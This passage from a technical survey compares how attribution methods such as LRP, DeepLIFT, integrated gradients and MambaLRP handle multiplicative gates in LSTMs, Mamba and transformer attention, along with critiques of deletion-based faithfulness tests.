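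Poerner and colleagues also looked at about 20,000 wrong predictions. They expected the top-scored word to be a singular noun if the network had predicted a singular verb, and a plural noun if it had predicted a plural one. For the LSTM, cell decomposition found such a noun in 57% of cases, LRP in 52% and gradient times input in 46%, compared with 81% to 92% when the prediction was correct. The methods may be less reliable when the network is wrong, or something other than a noun may have caused the error. In "few if any events in history", for example, "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb.

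Poerner and colleagues advise against cell decomposition, despite its good results on the LSTM, because it follows information only along the cell state and misses the multiplicative route through the hidden state. They suggest that GRUs may reorganise their memory abruptly, which would explain why the method does worse on them. Signal-take-all LRP also gives gates no relevance, but it passes relevance from a candidate back to earlier words. This added two points on the newsgroups test but did not change the agreement score.

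The study did not include CD, or any LRP rule other than signal-take-all.

### Using LRP to judge the network

Poerner and colleagues assumed that the network used the subject and judged the methods by it. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, reversed this, relying on LRP to find out whether an LSTM used the subject. The network was a language model with two layers of 650 units. Hao started the backward pass from the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, such as "are" minus "is", so that a positive score counts towards the correct form. The sentences came from ten templates, including these four:

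| Example | Correct verb | Subject has the largest score |
|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100% | 65% |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99% | 25% |

Across the ten templates, the two percentages had a correlation of 0.65. Hao concludes that the LSTM generally matches verbs with their subjects and does not rely on accidental patterns. The exception is the third type of sentence, where the noun nearest the verb probably determines the prediction.

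The last row is a reason for caution about the pointing game. The LSTM is almost always right, yet the subject rarely gets the largest score. Hao's explanation is that the first verb, "smile", already carries the grammatical number that "swim" needs. If the LSTM uses "smile", which is a sound strategy, a faithful method should give that verb a high score, but Poerner and colleagues' test would count this as a miss.

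LRP also gave "the" scores as large as those of the nouns, although "the" is the same in the singular and the plural. The scores of "the" and the noun tended to have opposite signs (correlation −0.73), so their sum was only about 30% of the noun's score, plus a constant. Hao takes this as evidence that determiners adjust the strength of the noun's information, but it could also be an error in LRP. Hao cites the arithmetic tests in support of LRP, but the LSTMs in those tests had a single memory cell, and signal-take-all did worse on LSTMs with more cells. Replacing "the" with another determiner and rerunning the network would help decide between the two explanations.

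### Why one study found LRP weak on LSTMs

One early deletion test seems to contradict these results. In *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) trained a 64-unit LSTM on film reviews and replaced words with zeros in order of their scores. According to Poerner and colleagues' summary, leave-one-out, gradient times input and integrated gradients tied for first, ahead of LRP and DeepLIFT.

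The difference lies in the gates. Ancona and colleagues implemented both LRP and DeepLIFT as backpropagation with altered slopes for the activation functions, $\phi(z)/z$ for LRP and the average slope from the baseline for DeepLIFT. They left the gradient of a product unchanged, so relevance flowed into the gates as well as the signals. In the two-word example, this gives

$$\text{LRP gate word} = u \cdot \frac{\sigma(u)}{u}\cdot s = 0.119, \qquad \text{DeepLIFT gate word} = u\cdot\frac{\sigma(u)-\sigma(0)}{u}\cdot s = -0.381 .$$

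LRP and DeepLIFT both give the signal word a score of 0.119. The LRP scores add up to twice the output and count the gate word as evidence for the class it suppressed. The DeepLIFT scores match those of leave-one-out, which is reasonable here, but they sum to −0.262 and so break the completeness that DeepLIFT is meant to guarantee. In an LSTM, the error recurs at every product and every time step.

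Sigmoid units cause a further problem. The ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ is about 50 at $z = 0.01$ and grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero, so a half-open gate can produce very large scores. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP also failed in networks with sigmoid units and no products, and suspected that this ratio was the cause. Treating the gates as fixed weights avoids both problems. In a later version of their paper, they acknowledge that LRP with an adjusted product rule had given interesting results on LSTMs, but object that it needs special code. A later technique, freezing the gates during backpropagation, largely resolves that objection.

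Ancona and colleagues never tested signal-take-all LRP, so their results don't conflict with the other two studies on that method. Gradient times input, however, tied for first place in their test but came well behind LRP in the other two studies. The treatment of gates can't explain this difference, because gradient times input has no special rule for gates. The design of the deletion test is a more likely cause.

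### Newer criticism of deletion tests

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of replacement for deleted inputs can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. If the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, replacing input $i$ with zero changes it by $w_i x_i$. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out all compute this number, so they rank the inputs perfectly. If a test on the same model instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the average change is $w_i/2$, which doesn't depend on $x_i$, and the plain gradient scores best.

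Picard and colleagues found the same instability in image networks, where the rankings of more than 15 methods changed with the choice of replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore runs its deletion tests with two kinds of replacement. The linear case also suggests why gradient times input did well in Ancona and colleagues' test: they replaced words with zeros, and in two-class sentiment many words contribute almost independently. For a simple feedforward network trained on the same reviews, all the methods they compared gave nearly the same results.

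The number of deleted words matters too. In the later version of their paper, Ancona and colleagues define sensitivity-$n$, which requires the scores of every group of $n$ inputs to add up to the change in output when zeros replace the whole group. Leave-one-out satisfies it for $n=1$ by construction, and completeness is the case where $n$ is the total number of inputs. They prove that none of the methods they studied can satisfy it for every $n$ unless the network behaves linearly. In the two-word example, $n=1$ requires scores of 0.119 and −0.381, but $n=2$ requires them to add up to 0.119, which they miss by 0.381, the size of the interaction.

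They then measured how well the summed scores predicted the effect of removing random groups of different sizes. Leave-one-out was best for small groups and got steadily worse as the groups grew, while integrated gradients was better suited to large ones. Arras and colleagues removed at most three words, which favours methods that resemble leave-one-out.

Some criteria keep the chosen words instead of removing them. Shanklin and colleagues contrast two that researchers often use together. If $R$ is the set of top-scored words and $F$ the probability of the predicted class, they are

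$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(R \text{ alone}).$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but the two can conflict when words are redundant. Suppose a network's score is $\tanh(3a+3b) + 0.2d$, with all three words present ($a=b=d=1$). Removing the first word hardly changes the score, and keeping only that word preserves most of it. Removing the third word lowers the score by 0.2, but keeping only that word leaves just 0.2 of the original 1.2. The third word is therefore the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and the first is better by sufficiency.

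With a gate, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both favour an explanation that omits the gate word's effect. In the two-word example, choosing the signal word gives a comprehensiveness of 0.119 and a sufficiency of −0.381, while choosing the gate word gives −0.381 and 0.119. Both criteria therefore prefer the signal word, even though the gate word removed most of the evidence. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation must justify the choice of criterion. An auditor who wants to know why a positive word had so little effect needs a criterion that also tests the gate word.

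*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) objects that deletion tests compare outputs without checking whether the network reached the new output by the same internal computation. This objection is especially relevant to recurrent networks. In an LSTM, removing an early word changes every later gate value, so the network may process the shortened sentence quite differently. The paper's experiments used images, and nobody seems to have measured how much gate values change during a deletion test on text.

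Including a random ordering is an easy check that helps catch methods whose scores look respectable but are no better than chance. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), random scores reached 0.707 on one perturbation measure for a large transformer applied to film reviews, compared with 0.698 for gradient times input and 0.694 for DeepLIFT.

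### Recent tests on sensors and patients

The newest comparisons on recurrent networks use sensor readings and medical records instead of sentences. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained LSTMs to predict how many more flights a simulated jet engine would last. They replaced the 20% of readings with the largest absolute scores by zeros and measured how far the prediction moved, in flight cycles:

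| Engine data | Integrated gradients | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| one operating condition | 35.8 | 35.3 |
| six conditions, first set | 41.5 | 60.8 |
| six conditions, second set | 35.1 | 51.6 |

Leave-one-out, applied here to three neighbouring time steps of one sensor at a time, clearly leads when there are six operating conditions. But the results with six conditions come from one LSTM per dataset and only 20 engines. Both methods also use zeros to represent missing readings, as the test does, and Picard and colleagues warn about this situation. Nguyen and colleagues did not report a random ordering for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the change would follow from blanking any 20% of the readings.

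They also retrained the LSTM from a different random start. The rank correlation between the scores for the two networks was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for leave-one-out, compared with 0.98 when they only added slight noise to the input. The lower correlation after retraining matters to an engineer who wants to know which part of the engine is wearing out. Two networks can make similar predictions from different sensors, so the lower correlation is not evidence that the methods are unfaithful.

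In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on hospital records. They used three networks (the recurrent StageNet, StageNet with attention, and a transformer) and three tasks, such as predicting death. They scored each method by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency. Integrated gradients beat random attributions in all nine combinations of network and task. DeepLIFT beat them in six and lost to them in three, all with attention-based networks.

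The result for DeepLIFT looks very different from that of Poerner and colleagues, who found it among the best methods. The networks and the data differ, and Fan and colleagues describe DeepLIFT only in general terms, without a rule for products, so their result is weak evidence about the version that treats gates as weights. KernelSHAP also beat random scores every time, but Fan and colleagues estimate that it would take 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task.

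### Which methods have met

Few studies tested the same set of methods, so an overall ranking has to combine results from different networks and tests. This table covers the main comparisons:

| Study | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Leave-one-out | Cell decomposition | CD | LRP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancona and colleagues | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | gates as ordinary units | gates as ordinary units |
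| Murdoch and colleagues | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Poerner and colleagues | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | signal-take-all | gates as weights |
| Arras and colleagues | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | all four rules | – |
| Fan and colleagues | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Nguyen and colleagues | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |

None of these studies compared CD with DeepLIFT. Nor did any compare the proportional, absolute or equal-shares rules with integrated gradients, cell decomposition or DeepLIFT. Only Arras and colleagues compared CD with signal-take-all LRP. The two methods did equally well at finding supporting words, but LRP did better on opposing words and on subtraction.

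No study compared integrated gradients, CD and LRP with one another. Arras and colleagues left out integrated gradients because of two earlier studies, one of which relied largely on agreement with sentiment labels and the other on the pointing game. The table omits generalised CD, which assigns interactions to the signal as signal-take-all LRP does and would be the most informative method to compare with it.

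## Gates in Mamba and other newer sequence models

Most of the evidence comes from LSTMs and GRUs, whose gates are sigmoid units that depend on the previous hidden state. Newer recurrent models still multiply quantities together, but in many of them the gates don't depend on the previous hidden state, and in some the gates can be negative. Among these newer models, researchers have tested attribution methods mainly on Mamba. In Mamba, the signal-take-all rule that did best on LSTMs works well for the gates inside the recurrence but does worse than equal shares at the gate after the recurrence.

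### How Mamba computes

Mamba is a selective state-space model, which means that it updates its memory with a linear recurrence whose coefficients depend on the current input. For one channel with input $x_t$, state $h_t$ and output $y_t$,

$$h_t = \bar A_t \odot h_{t-1} + \bar B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t, \qquad \bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t .$$

The network computes the step size $\Delta_t$ and the vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input, while $A$ is a learned negative constant. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each word with a few preceding ones, and the result passes through the activation function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$. After the recurrence, the block multiplies $y_t$ by the output of another SiLU, which depends only on the block's input at that position. A full model stacks many of these blocks.

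| LSTM | Nearest equivalent in Mamba | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| forget gate | $\bar A_t$ | doesn't depend on the previous state |
| input gate | $\bar B_t$ | can be negative, and shares $\Delta_t$ with $\bar A_t$ |
| candidate | $x_t$ | no tanh |
| output gate | $C_t$ and the final SiLU gate | can be negative, and the result doesn't feed the next step |

When $A=-1$, Mamba's decay of the old memory matches a forget gate exactly. The step size is $\Delta_t = \ln(1+e^{u})$, where $u$ is a linear function of the input, so the old memory is multiplied by $e^{-\Delta_t} = 1/(1+e^u) = \sigma(-u)$. The two-word example therefore applies here too. If the gate word has $u = 2$ and adds nothing to the memory, a memory of 1 shrinks to 0.119.

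Within a block, an earlier word can change a later word's coefficients only through the short convolution, so there is almost no multiplicative interaction through the hidden state. In the second block, earlier words can affect later coefficients more broadly, because that block's input contains context from the first.

The final gate behaves less like an LSTM gate because its value isn't confined to the range from 0 to 1. At an input of −2, for example, its value is −0.238. Unlike an LSTM gate, it can therefore reverse a signal's sign.

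### MambaLRP step by step

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) extended LRP to Mamba in *MambaLRP*. They began with gradient times input, found three operations where it fails to conserve relevance, and held part of each operation constant during the backward pass.

The first is the SiLU activation. Its slope is $\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma'(z)$, so the product of the slope and the input exceeds the output by $z^2\sigma'(z)$. At $z=2$, the product is 2.18 and the output is 1.76. MambaLRP holds $\sigma(z)$ constant, which removes the excess.

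The second is the recurrence, where extra gradient flows through the coefficients because they depend on the input. MambaLRP holds $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ constant, so the backward pass treats the recurrence as an ordinary linear one. Each input's relevance then follows its term in

$$h_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T}\bar A_k\Big)\odot \bar B_j\, x_j .$$

This is signal-take-all applied to the forget and input gates. In the two-word example, the signal word again gets 0.119 and the gate word gets 0.

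The third is the final gate, where gradient times input doubles the relevance, as it does at any product. MambaLRP prevents this by holding half of the product constant, which gives the gate and the signal equal shares. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues considered freezing the gate instead, as signal-take-all does, but argue that equal shares better preserve the direction of the gradient. Halving the product's gradient changes only its length, whereas freezing the gate removes the part that comes through the gate's branch. They rejected freezing the signal because the signal's branch carries the information from earlier words.

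### Faithfulness tests

To test the scores, they removed inputs in order of score and tracked the logit of the predicted class. Their measure is the area under the curve when the lowest-scored inputs go first, minus the area when the highest-scored go first, so higher is better. These are the results for two language models trained to classify film reviews and for Vision Mamba, an image classifier:

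| Method | Reviews, 1.4 billion parameters | Reviews, 2.8 billion parameters | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.106 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.106 | −0.043 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.322 | 1.217 |
| Implicit attention with gradients | 0.626 | 0.341 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the new rules | 0.961 | 0.820 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 1.157 | 4.715 |

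Gradient times input is no better than random here, although it clearly beat random on LSTMs. Integrated gradients does better, but still much worse than MambaLRP. Part of that gap may be numerical error, because integrated gradients used only 30 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues needed for their LSTM.

Changing one rule at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to MambaLRP | Film reviews | Images |
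|---|---|---|
| none | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| SiLU rule removed | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| coefficients of the recurrence not held constant | 0.577 | 0.144 |
| final gate left to double the relevance | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| final gate frozen (signal-take-all) | 1.577 | 3.592 |

Holding the recurrence's coefficients constant matters most by far, which agrees with the success of signal-take-all on LSTMs. At the final gate, however, signal-take-all does worse than leaving the doubling uncorrected, so the gate's branch seems to carry information that the scores should include. The table doesn't show whether equal shares would also work inside the recurrence, because the only alternative tested there was the ordinary gradient.

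### Why the two gates favour different rules

The position of the gate explains part of the difference. On LSTMs, the equal-shares rule loses relevance at every time step. Mamba's final gate comes after the recurrence, so the rule splits relevance there once per block, however long the text is.

The derivation of signal-take-all also depends on the gate's activation function, because it relies on the sigmoid never being zero. A SiLU gate is zero when its input is zero, so removing either the gate's input or the signal makes the product of gate and signal zero, and the derivation no longer singles out the signal. Arras and colleagues had already noted in their chapter on LSTMs that a different gate design suggests a different rule.

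Shapley values lead to the same conclusion. With a zero baseline and no bias, a SiLU gate is zero when its input is zero, so neither the gate nor the signal produces anything alone. The whole product is therefore an interaction, and the Shapley value splits it equally between the two, as equal shares do. A sigmoid gate is 0.5 when its input is zero, so it still lets half the signal through, which is why equal shares were wrong in the two-word example.

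Lu, Odry and colleagues (2023) also criticise signal-take-all, but for a gate outside sequence modelling. In *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis*, they explain a classifier of brain scans in which the product of a tanh signal and a sigmoid gate sets an attention weight. They argue that signal-take-all ignores the gate's contribution, and instead divide the relevance in proportion to absolute values. Inverting the image values in the regions with the highest relevance lowered the classifier's performance more when their version chose the regions than when signal-take-all did. The study covered 166 patients, and the paper shows the comparison only as a plot.

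### Sharing credit inside the recurrence

Mamba's forget gate still gets no score under MambaLRP, so suppression stays hidden. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, give it one by comparing the input with a reference, as DeepLIFT does. If a product $ab$ has the reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$, and $\Delta$ here means the change from the reference, the shares are

$$R_a = b^0\,\Delta a + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0\,\Delta b + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta b .$$

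These are the Shapley values of the product (0.310 and −0.190 in the two-word example), so the suppression is visible after a single backward pass. New content enters the memory as the product of step size, $B_t$ and input, and each factor receives a third of any interaction among all three.

Kakati and Puhan tested the method on two sizes of VMamba, an image model that scans each picture in four directions. The models have no final gate, so the test concerns only the recurrence. They used the same kind of measure as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replacing pixels with the average colour:

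| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.117 | −0.060 |
| Integrated gradients, average-colour baseline | 0.420 | 0.488 |
| Integrated gradients, noise baselines | 2.539 | 2.684 |
| MambaLRP | 3.876 | 3.716 |
| MambaLIFT, noise references | 4.160 | 3.810 |

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP is small, and it nearly vanished when blurred pixels replaced the originals. The lead may also owe more to the choice of reference than to the sharing rule. In the trials that Kakati and Puhan used to choose their settings, MambaLIFT scored at most 3.831 with an average-colour reference, compared with 3.848 for MambaLRP. It scored higher than MambaLRP with noise references, reaching 4.098. Giving the gates a share of the credit therefore did no harm in this test, but the results show little sign that it helped.

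Another experiment varied how the interaction between the old memory and its forget gate is divided between them. Assigning all of it to the memory gave a map that correlated at 0.94 with the map from the even split, but assigning all of it to the gate gave a correlation of only 0.54. Both alternatives are complete, but Kakati and Puhan report only how similar the maps are, not which version is most faithful.

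They also tested the gates' scores directly by resetting the step size, $B_t$ and $C_t$ to their reference values, one block at a time, and measuring the drop in the logit. With noise references, the correlation between this drop and the relevance of those coefficients was −0.09. The corresponding correlation for the content written into memory was 0.29. Resetting a gate removes its whole interaction with the signal, while the score includes only half of it, but for a single product the drop and the score would still tend to be correlated. Later blocks probably respond to the change in ways that the scores don't capture. A gate's negative score in MambaLIFT therefore follows consistently from the method's rules for assigning relevance, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the gate behaved differently.

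### Unrolling the recurrence

Other methods use the expansion of the state directly, as cell decomposition did for the LSTM. The coefficient that links input $j$ to output $i$ is $C_i^\top\big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar A_k\big)\bar B_j$, which plays the same role as an attention weight in a transformer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) extends an earlier version of this idea by including the convolution and the final gate. It also gives comparable coefficient matrices for RWKV and Griffin, two other gated recurrent language models.

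In these matrices, the final gate multiplies all the weights for one output position and channel by the same number, so it changes the ranking of the inputs only because gate values differ between channels. Including the gate raised the overlap between the maps and the outlines of objects in photographs from 55.8% to 62.5%. This overlap measures plausibility more than faithfulness, but the full matrices also did better than the earlier version in tests that masked pixels. Wolf and colleagues report similar trends for RWKV.

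The gate's value is part of the matrix, but the matrix is treated as fixed, so the input gets no credit for its effect on the gate. The attention-based maps that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested also contain no negative values, so they can't show evidence against a class. *LaTIM* (2025) describes a finer decomposition into the contributions of individual tokens, for both Mamba and its successor Mamba-2.

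*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign of each token's contribution. It computes the token's term in the state that a video classifier reads, multiplies it by the final gate's value, and projects the result onto the target class. This takes one forward pass. The gate again acts as a fixed weight, so READ in effect uses signal-take-all where MambaLRP uses equal shares.

Their tests give each method some wins. They subtracted the area under a removal curve from the area under an insertion curve, and found these differences for a small video model on three datasets:

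| Method | Ranking whole frames | Ranking regions within frames |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.081, 0.074, 0.138 | 0.205, 0.236, 0.250 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184, 0.139, 0.253 | 0.451, 0.536, 0.564 |
| READ | 0.154, 0.144, 0.298 | 0.364, 0.433, 0.467 |

MambaLRP is clearly better at finding regions, but READ is better at ranking frames on two of the three datasets. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate rule, because the methods also differ in other ways. For example, READ doesn't account for how later blocks transform an earlier block's output.

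The frame scores also show a familiar bias towards inputs near the end of the scan. One of the model's scans runs backwards, so it processes the first frame last, just before the state goes to the classifier. On one dataset, MambaLRP gave the first frame the highest score in 67% of clips, compared with 28% for READ and about 6% expected by chance. READ reduces the bias by partly dividing out how strongly any content at that position could have reached the classifier. This correction could hide a true effect if the network relies on the first frame because its memory of the others has faded.

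### Attention weights as gates

Transformers have no recurrence, but they contain a similar product. An attention layer computes $\sum_j \alpha_{j} v_j$, where the value $v_j$ is the signal, holding content from token $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{j}$ acts as a gate that sets how much of it passes. Unlike LSTM gates, the weights come from a softmax and add up to 1, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others.

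Arras and colleagues (2025) point out that a common form of LRP for transformers holds the attention weights constant, which is the signal-take-all rule. A newer variant, AttnLRP, gives the attention weight and the value equal shares of the relevance. It passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the query and key vectors, which determine the weight. A third method, ALTI-Logit, also holds the attention weights constant but doesn't trace relevance back through the feedforward layers.

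They compared the methods on about 29,000 sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. Each method explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms. This table gives the percentage of correct predictions for which the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
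|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, weights constant | 69 | 56 | 74 | 82 | 69 | 75 |
| AttnLRP, equal shares | 78 | 64 | 71 | 78 | 88 | 89 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 87 | 89 | 69 | 61 |
| Gradient times input | 29 | 21 | 26 | 32 | 37 | 38 |

Random scores would reach 8% on BERT, 28% on GPT-2 and 24% on Llama. On BERT and Llama, equal shares do better than both methods that hold the weights constant, but on GPT-2 they do worse. Arras and colleagues could not explain this difference between the model families, which have mostly similar components. The results make it hard to recommend one rule for all attention layers. As in the earlier agreement tests, the network may also rely on a word other than the subject.

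Jin and colleagues also applied CD to BERT, a transformer, where its phrase scores agreed less well with people's ratings than they did on an LSTM. An attention layer poses the same problem for CD as a forget gate does, because words outside a phrase help set the weight on a value from inside it.

### Designs without a direct test

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rules to work for other models with multiplicative gates, including RWKV and Mamba-2, but did not test them on those models. Arras and colleagues suggest extending their agreement test to state-space models and to xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM. Comparisons of gate rules on xLSTM, gated linear attention, or hybrids of Mamba and attention are hard to find. Hybrids would be especially informative because their recurrent gates, SiLU gates and attention weights might each need a different rule.

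None of the Mamba studies used a task like subtraction, where the correct score for each input is known. They relied mostly on removing or masking inputs, which can't show whether a method gives a suppressing word the right sign. The two-word example could easily be turned into such a task if one token wrote a number, a later token erased part of it, and the model had to report what remained.
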